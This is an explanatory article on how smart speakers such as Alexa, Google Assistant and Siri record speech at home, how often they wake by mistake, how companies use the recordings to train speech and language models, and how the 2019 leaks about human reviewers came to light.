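# Speech Recorded at Home by Voice Assistants as Training Data for AI Models

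## What do voice assistants record at home, and what do they keep?

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song or setting a timer. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri are the best known. At home, people mostly use them through a smart speaker, which has microphones and an internet connection. Anyone in the room can talk to it. Much of the speech processing happens on the company's servers, so the device usually sends a recording of the request there. Companies keep many of these recordings, or transcripts of them, and use some to train AI models.

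The account holder registers the device and accepts its terms. But an Alexa speaker works without a sign-in or a check of who is talking, so it also records partners, children and guests who never accepted those terms. How much of their speech reaches a server depends on what starts and stops a recording. This section uses Alexa as its example because the public record on this is much fuller for Amazon than for its competitors.

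### From microphone to storage

The microphones in a smart speaker run all the time. Software on the device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of a wake word, the word or phrase (such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google") that makes the device start recording and sending audio. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says the device does not store audio or send it to the cloud until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. However, the device does hold a short buffer of the most recent sound, so the audio sent to Amazon starts slightly before the wake word, by a fraction of a second according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

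*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed outside account of what happens next. The researchers broke into the operating system of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic. The wake-word model on the device was under 2 megabytes and used about half of the processor's time. It scored sound from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.57 counted as the wake word. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the device sent nothing. While the Echo was playing music or carrying a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, so weaker matches also counted as the wake word.

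Once a score passed the threshold, the device's light came on and it started sending audio to Amazon, with a marker for where the wake word seemed to be. Amazon's servers then ran their own, more powerful check. If they found no wake word, they signaled the device to stop. This took a second or two, and by then at least one to two seconds of sound had left the house, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the servers confirmed the wake word, they transcribed the speech, worked out a reply, sent it back as an audio file and signaled the device to stop sending. A recording that passes both checks can easily last ten seconds or more.

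Those thresholds come from one old speaker running October 2019 software, and Amazon may well have changed them since. The sequence still matches Amazon's description: detection on the device, a second check in the cloud, a transcript, and a reply.

Amazon keeps the recording, the transcript and Alexa's response in a history that the account holder can view, with related requests grouped into a "chat". The account holder can delete these or have Amazon keep them for less time. Other data, such as reminders, shopping lists, orders and records of the actions Alexa took, can remain after that deletion. If a user sets up voice ID, which lets Alexa tell people apart, Amazon also stores a voiceprint, a numerical description of the user's voice, in the cloud and updates it over time.

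In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues found that Siri users could ask Apple to delete their recordings but had no way to hear them.

### Four kinds of captured speech

The simplest kind of recording is a request, which is speech that a person directs at the assistant on purpose. Some Echo speakers can switch on a lamp while offline, but they still upload the recording of the request once the connection returns.

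A recorded request can also contain other people's voices, as when someone asks for the weather while a partner is on the phone. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), from Samsung's US research arm, gives a rough sense of how common this can be. The researchers used 3,667 activations of a commercial assistant that human annotators had labelled as intended or unintended. Of the 2,358 intended ones, 525 had one other person speaking in the background and 159 had a small group. The labels can overlap, but at least 22% of these requests contained somebody else's speech. That share doesn't transfer directly to homes. The researchers assembled the data to test a classifier, and 483 of the requests had car noise in the background, so a good part of the data wasn't recorded in homes.

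A false wake, which Google calls a "false accept", is a recording that starts because the device wrongly detected its wake word. Nobody was talking to the assistant, so the microphone picks up either the television or ambient speech, meaning speech in the home that is not directed at any device.

Alexa can also listen for follow-up requests without a wake word. A setting called Follow Up Mode keeps the device ready for another request after Alexa replies. Amazon turns this mode on for compatible Echo devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant. On some models with a screen and camera, a person who faces the screen can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the system can get this wrong, for instance when someone asks Alexa a question and then turns to speak to another person in the room, but it gives no error rate. The false-wake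 figures below cover errors in wake-word detection, so they don't include remarks caught in Follow Up Mode.

All four are different from continuous recording, which standard smart speakers are not designed to do. Outside tests support the companies on this. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) filmed speakers from Amazon, Google, Apple and Harman Kardon (running Microsoft's Cortana) and logged their network traffic while television shows played. They found no evidence of constant recording. Schönherr and colleagues found that the speakers they tested sent microphone audio only while the indicator light was on. The one exception was a Xiaomi speaker sold for the Chinese market, which seemed to upload sounds that nearly matched its wake word while its light was off.

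### How often false wakes happen

An outside researcher can play television to a shelf of speakers, but only the manufacturer can count errors across millions of homes. Some of Amazon's numbers became public through *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings. They appear in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Robert Lasnik signed on March 31, 2026. There are four of them:

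- An Alexa device makes about 2.4 million decisions a month on whether it has heard the wake word.
- About 1 in every million of these decisions is a false wake.
- The average device has 1 to 3 false wakes a month.
- About 1 in every 100 recordings is a false wake.

The order gives these numbers in different places, but its false-wake figures agree. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 2.4 million decisions a month is close to one per second, day and night. At one error per million decisions, the device would have 2.4 false wakes a month, which is within the range of 1 to 3. If those false wakes are 1% of all recordings, the device makes between 100 and 300 recordings a month, or roughly 3 to 10 a day.

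*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) provides an independent count that falls near the middle of the range. Researchers put 15 Alexa speakers in the homes of older adults for four weeks each and identified 2,552 exchanges between a person and the assistant. That is about 170 per speaker, or about 180 in a 30-day month. The sample is small, and people may talk to a new device more than they will a year later.

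The error rates of one in a million and one in a hundred describe the same events, but they differ by a factor of ten thousand because the first rate includes every second of silence as a correct decision. The rate per recording is the useful one for working out what a training set contains. Around 10,000 of a million Alexa recordings picked at random would be false wakes.

Background voices may well add more ambient speech than false wakes do. Saraswat and colleagues found another person's voice in about 20% of the requests in their test data. If the share in real homes were only a tenth of that, it would be about 2% of requests, twice the rate of false wakes.

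These recordings capture only a small part of life at home. If each one lasts ten seconds, which is probably longer than a request to set a timer takes, 100 to 300 recordings come to between 17 and 50 minutes of audio, out of the 720 hours in a month. The false wakes among them would add up to 30 seconds at most.

The court's figures come from a stage of the case at which the judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, and they are not findings from a trial. False wakes also vary widely around the average, and the judge remarked that a household with a member named Alexa, or one that drives a Lexus, might have them every day. It is also unclear whether the count includes activations that the cloud check cut off after a second or two.

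The order also mentions the plaintiffs' evidence of "hundreds of millions" of false wakes since Alexa's launch, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Amazon had already sold more than 100 million Alexa devices by 2019, according to a company figure that Schönherr and colleagues cite. If most of those were in use, 1 to 3 false wakes per device would be enough to reach that total, and this would take a few months rather than more than a decade. Perhaps the total covers only some devices or some countries. The monthly rates are consistent with one another, so they are safer to use.

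### What the laboratory tests found

Before these numbers came out, the best evidence was experimental. Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each indicator light. They then played 24-hour blocks of audio twice each, using American television shows, newscasts, speech collections for training recognition models, and recordings of dinner parties in people's homes. Whenever a light came on, the researchers replayed that moment ten times to confirm the trigger. Two reviewers excluded every case in which someone had actually said the wake word or a close variant, such as "Alexander".

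The counts for the English wake words, over 13 days of audio, were these:

| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio | Of these, in one day of dinner-party recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 1 |
| Alexa | 100 | 1 |
| Computer | 80 | 3 |
| Amazon | 67 | 10 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 1 |

Most of the triggers were near-rhymes of the wake word. "A lesson" activated Alexa, and "a city" activated Siri. Six hours of environmental noise without speech activated nothing. The second check, in the cloud, let through only 8 of the Cortana triggers, but about half of those for many other wake words. The team also searched for phrases likely to trigger the speakers by measuring how close the sounds of ordinary words are to each wake word. When a synthetic voice read out phrases from the dinner parties, "my cereal" activated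 Siri and "fresh parmesan" activated the speaker listening for "Amazon".

These rates are far above the ones in the court order. With "Alexa" as the wake word, the five television shows produced 31 triggers in 120 hours, about one every four hours. At that rate, a household would reach three false wakes after twelve hours of television, or after 24 hours if only half passed the cloud check. Many homes surely play more television than that in a month. Part of the difference must come from the set-up, which put the smart speaker a metre from a loudspeaker playing speech continuously. Amazon's detection may also have improved since 2020, and the court's count may leave out some brief activations. The available figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. The dinner parties, the part of the experiment most like family conversation, produced one "Alexa" trigger in 24 hours, but a single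 event is too few to estimate a rate.

Dubois and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the same year, with 134 hours of Netflix shows. Across all the shows, the worst devices activated by mistake 0.40 times an hour. The highest rate for one device on a single show was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. Press reports from early 2020 cited up to 19 accidental recordings a day, but they predate the final analysis, which replaced the team's preliminary findings. Most activations were short, but a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record a few sentences. Almost every time a device lit up, it also sent audio to the cloud.

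The two studies disagree about which speakers do best. Schönherr and colleagues ranked the HomePod among the most robust, with one trigger in about 35 hours. Dubois and colleagues measured 0.38 an hour on the same product, more than ten times the rate. Different counting methods may explain some of this gap. Most of Dubois and colleagues' activations appeared in fewer than a quarter of their repeated runs, and Schönherr and colleagues' replay test would have removed many such erratic triggers. I would put little weight on either ranking of brands, particularly now that the software is more than six years older.

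The Samsung data from September 2026, the newest of these measurements, instead show how well software can recognise a false wake afterwards from the recording and its transcript. Of the 3,667 activations, 1,309 were unintended, but that share reflects how the researchers built the test set, not how often false wakes happen in homes. Saraswat and colleagues gave a language model the transcript along with information about the sound and the state of the device. At a strict setting, the model caught 25% of the unintended activations. Adding a memory of earlier mistakes raised this to 41%, and the rest still passed as genuine requests. At a looser setting without the memory, the model caught 55% but also rejected 21% of the real requests that had noise or other problems.

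A voice assistant can transcribe a line of television dialogue into sensible text, with nothing in the words to show that no one was speaking to the device. A company that wanted to keep ambient speech out of its training data would therefore have trouble finding all of it, even with the audio.

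## How are the recordings turned into training data?

To learn from a recording, a model needs a target, the output it should have produced for that sound. Training software compares the model's output with the target and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring the output a little closer to the target. It then repeats this with the next recording. Traditionally, the target was a transcript typed by a person. Speech companies have since found ways to avoid most of this typing, which lets them use far more audio.

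Speech recorded at home can be used to train three kinds of model: wake-word detectors; speech recognition models, which turn audio into text; and generative models, which compose the reply. A generative model works from the transcript or, if it is a speech language model, from the audio itself. There is good public evidence that companies train wake-word detectors and speech recognition models on users' recordings, but much weaker evidence that they train generative models on them.

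### Human transcripts

For supervised learning, a reviewer listens to a recording and types the words, and the model trains to produce the same text. Amazon gives the example of a reviewer who hears a customer ask for the weather in Austin and finds that Alexa mistook it for Boston. Google describes a similar procedure on its help page about speech models. It stores audio from users who have consented, reviewers annotate a portion of it, and the model learns to imitate the reviewers.

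Researchers score the result by word error rate, which is the number of words the model inserted, dropped or got wrong, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Most of the improvements below are relative. A 10% relative reduction means that the model makes 90 errors where it used to make 100 on the same speech.

### One model labels for another

Transcribing speech by hand is slow, so a company with millions of microphones in use will always have far more audio than transcripts. Teacher-student training can use the untranscribed audio because a large model, the teacher, produces the targets that a smaller model, the student, learns to match.

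Amazon's best-known example is more than seven years old. Parthasarathi and Strom (2019), in *Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech*, had 7,000 labelled hours of American English from Alexa devices in everyday use. To these they added a million hours from the same kinds of device without any labels. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained the teacher on the 7,000 labelled hours. It had 78 million weights and processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so later sounds could help it identify earlier ones.
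2. They ran the teacher over the unlabelled audio. For every 30 milliseconds of sound, it gave a probability to each of 3,183 small units of speech. The researchers stored only the 20 highest values.
3. They trained the student to match those probabilities. It had 24 million weights and could look only a fraction of a second ahead, as a model must if it is to answer people promptly. Every 275,000 hours or so, they took it back through the labelled recordings.
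4. They finished with a round of training on labelled recordings alone, because mistakes in the targets do more harm at that stage.

The student is therefore trained to match the teacher's probabilities, without a transcript. If the teacher can't distinguish a "b" from a "p", it splits the probability between them, and the student learns that split. Parthasarathi and Strom expected this to limit the damage from bad recordings, so they did very little cleaning. They sampled at random within each device type, matching the mix of devices in the labelled data, and did not filter out recordings with background speech or low model confidence.

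The 2019 data almost certainly included some ambient speech. In the court figures on Alexa, about 1 recording in 100 is a false wake. If that rate held for the 2019 data, and false wakes were as long as other recordings, they would make up about 10,000 of the million hours, more than the whole labelled set. The estimate would be too high if Amazon had already discarded recordings that failed its cloud check. Parthasarathi and Strom don't discuss whether it had.

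On a general test set, the finished model made 11.6% fewer errors than one trained only on the labelled hours. The reduction was 6.7% for the cleanest audio and 14.5% for some of the noisiest. It was slightly larger for non-native speakers (13.0%) than for native ones (11.6%). On difficult recordings made in a real room, it ranged from 9.8% with the device at the centre to 22.2% at one of the harder positions. The researchers published no absolute error rates, so the accuracy of both models is unknown.

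Adding more audio also had diminishing returns. At an intermediate stage, with the same 64-processor method, 100,000 hours of unlabelled audio cut errors by 7.8%, and a million hours cut them by 13.7%.

This was an acoustic model, only one part of a speech recognition system. It learned to identify the sounds people were making, and a separate language model predicted the likely words. By 2022 Amazon was using designs that combine the two. The speech recognition model trained in *ILASR* (Chennupati, Rao and colleagues, 2022), for example, has a component that predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Such a model learns some of what people say as well as how they sound.

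### Why fewer labels can mean more recordings

A company that needs fewer human transcripts can train on more of its recordings, because the need for transcripts had limited how much audio it could use. Parthasarathi and Strom had about 140 hours of unlabelled audio for every labelled hour. The extra audio also helps make up for the lower quality of machine annotations. Google says that, for equal amounts of audio, human annotations usually produce a better model than machine annotations. Machine annotations are easier to produce, so the model can learn from more audio.

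Recordings also go out of date as the words and phrases people use change. Chennupati and colleagues began with models trained on 480,000 hours of Amazon's in-house speech data. People had transcribed 120,000 of those hours, and a machine had transcribed the rest. The researchers then trained the models further on 180,000 hours from the first half of 2021, using transcripts written entirely by a teacher model. On ordinary 2021 test sets, one model's errors fell by only 0.4% to 3%. On a test set built around words and phrases that had become at least five times more common since 2020, errors fell by 20% to 24%. Relabelling old recordings would not have achieved this, because people had hardly used those phrases before.

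However, the updated model made about 3% more errors than the previous version on messages from 2018 and 2019. Including some of the older human-transcribed recordings in the training data reduced this increase slightly, which gives a company a reason to keep them.

Chennupati and colleagues designed their system so that Amazon would not have to store the new audio. A server receives a recording, the teacher model transcribes it, the student model trains on it once, and the system deletes it within ten minutes. No person hears it. Google has a similar method called ephemeral learning, which keeps the audio in a server's short-term memory for no more than a few minutes and trains on it there. Both methods still send people's speech to the company. The ILASR experiments also relied on stored data. In one of them, the researchers shuffled six months of recordings into random order, which required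 keeping the recordings.

People still listened to some recordings and transcribed them by hand, because the team needed reliable transcripts to test whether the machine-labelled training worked. The monthly test sets for 2021 alone averaged 70 hours each.

The extra audio arguably need not come from customers. In *Unified Semi-Supervised Pipeline for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Tadevosyan, Karpov and colleagues (2025) used public recordings under Creative Commons licences and had a model label them. Errors fell by 18% to 40% in Portuguese, 5% to 16% in Armenian and 2% to 8% in Spanish, which had less to gain because it already had plenty of labelled speech. Google also says in *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity* that it may need less audio for some languages over time.

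Public audio is a weaker substitute for recordings of conditions particular to a home, such as a child calling from the next room over a running tap. Amazon says it uses real interactions because Alexa has to handle its customers' accents and vocabulary and the rooms they speak in. The 2019 results partly support this, since the gains were largest in difficult acoustic conditions. However, Parthasarathi and Strom did not compare a million hours of Alexa audio with the same amount from another source.

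### Learning from unlabelled audio alone

Self-supervised learning needs neither a human nor a teacher model, because the target comes from the recording itself. The software hides part of the audio and trains the model to predict what is missing. Chennupati and colleagues, who discuss this approach but did not use it, describe three versions. The model can reconstruct the hidden sound directly, pick out the true code for the hidden stretch from among wrong ones (as in the system wav2vec 2.0), or predict which of a fixed set of sound categories belongs in the gap.

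After this stage the model cannot transcribe speech, but it has learned a good deal about how speech is structured. Engineers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as speech recognition or identifying who is talking.

Many speech language models use a related objective. The software converts sound into a sequence of discrete codes, and the model learns to predict the next code, much as a text model predicts the next word. In principle any recording will do, including a false wake that captured only two people discussing dinner. Developers can also build such models without home recordings. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) describes an open model trained on a mixture of 95% speech and 5% text. The speech came from public collections, the largest of which held 164,000 hours of English from YouTube, about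 a sixth of what Amazon had taken from Alexa devices seven years earlier. The developers chose collections with transcripts, so text labels still mattered.

### Training on the device

In federated learning, each device keeps its audio, trains a copy of the model on it, and sends only the changes to the weights back to a server. The server combines the changes from many devices into a new version of the model and sends that out for another round. Since nobody at the company can hear the audio, the training targets usually come from a teacher model or from the user's own behaviour.

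Google has used this method for wake-word detection. *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training* (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2022) describes training a small "Hey Google" detector on Android phones whose owners had opted in. The phones stored short clips from moments when Assistant had activated or nearly activated. The median phone held 175 clips, and clips averaged 1.7 seconds. Nearly 300,000 phones a day took part in training, in groups of 400, and a model took about a week to train.

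A teacher model labelled the clips, and the researchers used people's reactions to catch its mistakes. If a phone rejected a sound as not being "Hey Google" and the person then repeated the phrase, the rejection was probably wrong. To test how reliable these signals were, the researchers asked 117 people to play back their own clips, 11,908 in total, and mark whether each contained the phrase. When the phone had rejected a sound and nobody tried again, the rejection was correct 91% of the time. Discarding the clips without a reliable signal removed 60% of the training data.

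In live tests on phones, training only on the devices reduced false wakes by roughly 10% compared with a model trained on a server. Combining device and server training reduced them by 19% to 23%, with no clear change in how often the detector caught real wake words. These figures are estimates based on what users did after an activation, because no one could listen to the audio to check. The combined training, which worked best, still used recordings held by the company, including YouTube audio, speech bought from vendors and utterances from Google's logs.

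Smart speakers did not take part in the training, although the researchers intended the detector for them too. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* now describes the method for Assistant devices more generally. The setting is off by default. When it is on, a device may save up to 20 near-activations a day and keep them for up to 63 days. A device could therefore hold up to 1,260 clips at a time, or about 36 minutes of audio at the average clip length in the 2022 study. The device does not send these clips to Google's servers, but it would not save them if the setting were off.

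Google researchers have also applied federated learning to speech recognition. In *The Gift of Feedback*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2023) used the corrections people make on their devices when the software mishears them. These corrections are in effect free human labels.

Google explains in much more detail than its competitors how it trains its wake-word detectors. Amazon says that a team continually improves Alexa's detection, but does not say which recordings the team uses.

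### Have home recordings reached generative models?

The most direct evidence comes from Amazon. In 2023 the company announced a version of Alexa built on a large language model, and news outlets reported that customers' conversations would help train it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Is Using Your Conversations With Alexa to Train AI* reports that a spokesperson replied that the policy was not new. The spokesperson said Alexa already ran on several large language models, whose training sometimes used real conversations with users. The spokesperson also said Amazon used only an "extremely small fraction" of voice recordings this way, but could not give a number.

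Even a small fraction of Alexa's recordings can be a lot of speech. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says there are more than 600 million Alexa devices. If half of them are in use and each makes 100 recordings a month, the low end of the range implied by the court figures, they would produce 30 billion recordings a month. One in every ten thousand would be 3 million recordings a month.

The spokesperson also left open whether the models learned from the audio or only from transcripts. Transcripts seem more likely, since a text model doesn't process sound. For *Reject or Not?* (2025), smart-home researchers took transcripts from manufacturers' logs of real users, removed identifying details and publicly released 11,913 examples without the users' voices. They used the examples to test a language-model component that decides which utterances an assistant should ignore. When they needed audio,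 they had a synthetic voice read the transcripts aloud. The examples were test data, but there is no technical barrier to training on the same kind of text.

In its current documents, Amazon says it uses Alexa interactions "to train Amazon's machine learning models" and may use them to improve other products. Its reviewers also check whether Alexa's answer to a question about current events was accurate and suitably personalised, a judgement that is useful for training a generative model. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* covers voice assistants and lists audio, proprietary datasets and, in some cases, personal information among its training data, but it does not mention Alexa recordings by name. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies, recorded an update to Amazon's privacy notice in August 2026 under which the company may use personal information to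 develop generative AI.

Together, these documents make it likely that some Alexa transcripts have helped train language models for Alexa. They don't establish that Amazon trained Nova, its family of general-purpose models, on Alexa speech, though AWS names Nova among the models available to the Alexa teams. A reply that draws on an earlier conversation doesn't prove that any training took place either, because Alexa may have looked up a stored note, such as one saying that the user likes Thai food.

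Apple's position is more specific but harder to interpret. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (October 26, 2026), if users opt in, the company may use their transcripts to fine-tune Siri, Search, Translate and speech recognition models, among others. If they don't opt in, Apple does not store the audio. But *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, of the same date, allows Apple to use other data about requests for fine-tuning, and by default Apple also stores search queries made through Siri.

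But Apple also says that it does not train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features, on users' private data or interactions. Apple (2026) said this in a January disclosure of its training data and repeated it in June, when it introduced the third generation of these models. The sources it lists include licensed data, synthetic data and studies with participants.

Apple may fine-tune speech recognition models on Siri transcripts, but it excludes user interactions from the training of its foundation models. These positions are compatible if the fine-tuned models are separate, smaller ones. That distinction is becoming harder to draw, because one of the new foundation models, which runs on the device and produces expressive voices, also improves dictation, a speech recognition task. Apple has not explained which rule applies to a foundation model that also does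 speech recognition.

Google uses the audio that people choose to save to improve its audio recognition and the services that depend on it, such as Assistant. Google's documents leave unclear whether it also uses this audio to train Gemini, its main family of generative models, because its help page on training covers only speech models and does not mention Gemini. This now matters for Siri too, because Google and Apple (2026) announced in January that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini. Apple's promise about its own training does not cover what Google used to train Gemini.

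## Who has listened to the recordings, and how did it become known?

Supervised training needs human review, in which employees or contractors listen to recordings or read transcripts to label or check them. By 2019 thousands of people were doing this work for the makers of voice assistants, mostly without users' knowledge. The public learned of it between April and August of that year, when reviewers talked to journalists and some gave them recordings.

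### The leaks of 2019

Amazon's programme became known first, in April, when seven people who had worked on it described it to Bloomberg despite having signed nondisclosure agreements. According to Bloomberg's report, which the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) also carried, thousands of Amazon staff and contractors reviewed Alexa recordings in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two workers in Bucharest said they worked nine hours a day and that each reviewer handled as many as 1,000 clips a shift, or about one every 32 seconds. Reviewers also had to transcribe accidental recordings, including some that began with a blaring television. One person said each reviewer transcribed up to 100 accidental recordings a day.

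Most of the work was dull. One man in Boston searched the recordings for "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the singer. But reviewers also heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help, and two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings. Two employees in Romania who had asked for guidance on such cases said they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

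In its FAQ, Amazon told customers that it used their requests to train its speech recognition and language understanding systems, but it did not explicitly mention human listeners. Customers could opt out of having their recordings used to develop new features, but Amazon said reviewers might still analyse the recordings of those who did.

In July, VRT NWS, the Belgian public broadcaster's news service, published *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. A man who worked for a Google subcontractor had shown its reporters the review system, and they listened to more than 1,000 recordings from Google Home speakers and the Assistant phone app. Thousands of people worldwide used the system, about a dozen of them for Dutch. According to Fox News, one contractor transcribed around 1,000 clips a week, far fewer than the Bucharest workers. Software drafted each transcript, and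 the reviewer corrected it in detail, including coughs, and noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child.

In 153 of the recordings, nobody had clearly given the "Okay Google" command. These included bedroom conversations, heated arguments, parents talking to their children and professional phone calls. One reviewer had transcribed a recording of a woman who was definitely in distress. Reviewers had instructions for account numbers and passwords, but VRT NWS's sources said there were no clear guidelines for a case like that.

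Google stated in its terms that it recorded and stored what people said to the Assistant, but not that anyone would listen to the recordings. MIT Technology Review (2019) found no mention of human contractors on the company's privacy policy page either. In a Dutch video about the Assistant, Google employees had assured viewers that they were not being eavesdropped on.

On July 26, the Guardian published an anonymous contractor's account of grading Siri recordings for Apple. Graders judged whether the user had meant to activate Siri and whether Siri had done what the user wanted. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the contractor said they regularly overheard conversations about doctors' appointments, drug deals and couples having sex. VentureBeat listed some of the sounds and movements that could activate Siri by accident, including a zipper, the word "Syria" and raising an Apple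 Watch at a certain angle. Most clips lasted a few seconds, but accidental ones could last up to 30. Many of these recordings came from phones and watches, so they also included speech outside the home.

Apple had been more open than Amazon or Google. According to VentureBeat, Apple had acknowledged screening some Siri recordings. Apple also said in a security white paper, which few iPhone owners are likely to have read, that it kept the recordings for six months under a random identifier, and sometimes for longer without one.

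The whistleblower, Thomas Le Bonniec, gave up his anonymity in May 2020 in an open letter to European data protection authorities. He had worked for an Apple subcontractor in Cork, Ireland, and left in 2019 over ethical concerns. He wrote that he had listened to hundreds of recordings a day and had heard people discuss cancer, dead relatives, religion and sexuality without intending to activate Siri. The recordings included users' relatives, children and colleagues. French prosecutors later opened an investigation into Siri after a complaint based on his account.

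Another former reviewer gave the Irish Examiner a less dramatic account. The reviewer said Apple's contractors had to get through more than 1,000 recordings a shift. According to IAPP's summary, *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*, the reviewer remembered mostly ordinary commands, with occasional personal data or snippets of conversation.

The two accounts are compatible. Even if only 2% of clips contained something private, a reviewer who heard 1,000 clips in a shift would hear 20 private ones. Most of the work would be routine, but people would remember the private clips.

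The August reports concerned products less like smart speakers. A Microsoft contractor gave documents, screenshots and audio to Motherboard, the technology site of Vice. The recordings, typically five to ten seconds long, came from Skype's translation feature and from Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. For a Skype clip, the reviewer chose the best of several machine translations or wrote a new one. The contractor had heard what sounded like phone sex, and people reading out full addresses to Cortana. Some reviewers worked from home. Skype's help page told users that the company analysed their sentences and fed corrections back into its systems, but not that people did the analysing.

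A few months later, another former Microsoft reviewer described working from home in Beijing. According to Sophos, a security company, he accessed the clips with a simple username and password. Microsoft's contractor sent these login details to new workers in unencrypted emails, and everyone who started in the same year had the same password.

The last of the 2019 reports had the least to do with voice assistants. In *Facebook Stops Recording Users' Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns* (Frier, 2019), anonymous workers told Bloomberg that Facebook paid hundreds of contractors to transcribe users' conversations, some with vulgar content, without telling the contractors where the audio came from. At least some of the contractors worked for the outsourcing firm TaskUs, where staff called Facebook "Prism". Facebook said the audio came from people who had chosen to have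 their voice chats in Messenger transcribed. Its data-use policy did not mention audio or human reviewers.

With both Skype and Messenger, the complaint was about who was listening. Users had deliberately turned on a feature that processed their speech, so the reports gave no figure for the share of recordings made by accident.

### How much listening is 0.2%?

Google told VRT NWS that its language experts reviewed only about 0.2% of audio fragments. Amazon said it reviewed "an extremely small sample". Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) reports that the share for Siri was under 1% of daily activations. Even if these statements are accurate, the share of recordings reviewed is a poor guide to how many homes reviewers have listened to.

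If a speaker makes 100 recordings a month, the low end of the range implied by the court figures for Alexa, it makes 1,200 a year. If reviewers pick 0.2% of all recordings at random, they will hear an average of 2.4 from this home each year, and the chance that they hear at least one is 1 − 0.998<sup>1200</sup>, or about 91%. A company could therefore review only one recording in 500 and hear something from about nine in ten homes with this much use within a year. At 300 recordings a month, the chance rises above 99.9%. It would be much lower for people who rarely use an assistant, and Google's 0.2% figure also covered phones.

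The size of Amazon's workforce allows a rough check. If 1,000 reviewers each handled 1,000 clips a day for 21 working days, they would review 21 million clips a month. Amazon had sold about 100 million Alexa devices by then. If half were in use and each made 100 to 300 recordings a month, the total would be 5 to 15 billion. The reviewed clips would be 0.14% to 0.42% of these, which Amazon could fairly call a very small sample. The true share could be lower, because 1,000 clips a day was the upper end of what the workers reported and some clips may have gone to several reviewers. It could also be higher, because Amazon may have had more than 1,000 people transcribing. The court's figures on use also come from later years.

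The calculations also assume that recordings were selected at random, which does not seem to have been the case at Google. VRT NWS reports that Google sent reviewers the recordings its software had difficulty with. These are more useful for training, since a company learns little from transcribing speech the software already recognizes. Reviewers therefore probably heard people with unfamiliar accents, and rooms where several people were talking, more often than random selection would have produced.

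False wakes also seem to have been more common among reviewed clips than among all recordings. They made up about 15% of the recordings that VRT NWS heard, and the Amazon figures of up to 100 accidental recordings among up to 1,000 clips suggest about 10%. According to the court figures, only about 1% of all Alexa recordings were false wakes. If the share was also 1% at Google, and 15% of its reviewed clips were false wakes, then a false wake had about a 3% chance of reaching a reviewer, fifteen times the average for all recordings.

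That gap could also exist because wake-word detection was much worse in 2019, or because the Google contractor picked striking clips to show reporters. But selecting recordings by difficulty would produce the same pattern, and the companies' percentages can't be used to tell whether this happened.

### Names and addresses spoken aloud

The companies' other defence was that reviewers did not know whom they were hearing. Google replaced the username with a serial number. Apple did not attach the user's Apple ID to the recordings, according to Silicon Republic. Microsoft said it removed user and device identification numbers.

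These measures remove information stored alongside the recording but don't change the recording itself. If a person says their home address when asking for directions, the reviewer hears it and has to type it out correctly. Google's reviewers checked the spelling of unfamiliar names and addresses by looking them up on Google or Facebook, and VRT NWS found that they often learned who was speaking by doing so.

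VRT NWS reporters used addresses and other details in the clips to find the people recorded, then played them the clips. One man said the voice was undeniably his own. A couple from Waasmunster immediately recognised their son and grandchild, which shows that relatives can recognise a voice even when what is said doesn't identify the speaker.

Some reviewers had information about the user as well as the audio. Amazon said its employees had no direct access to information that could identify the person or account, but a screenshot that Bloomberg saw showed the customer's first name, an account number and the device's serial number, though no surname or address. *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (Price, 2019) notes a follow-up later that April, in which Bloomberg reported that some team members could also see customers' geographic coordinates and look up their homes in mapping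 software. Engadget reports that some Siri clips came with contacts, locations and app data linked to the request.

### What the companies changed

Google at first defended the practice as crucial to developing products such as the Assistant and, according to ITPro's *Google defends eavesdropping on smart speaker recordings*, said it would investigate the leak. Within weeks it suspended human review, as Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings against it. In September 2019 it said it would resume review only for users who confirmed they wanted to take part.

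Apple suspended Siri grading worldwide on August 2, a week after the Guardian's report. Later that month it announced that it would keep audio only from people who opted in, and that its own employees would listen to it instead of contractors. According to Consumer Reports (2019), Apple also promised to delete recordings that Siri had made by accident. This requires identifying such recordings first, a task that Samsung's researchers still found difficult in 2026.

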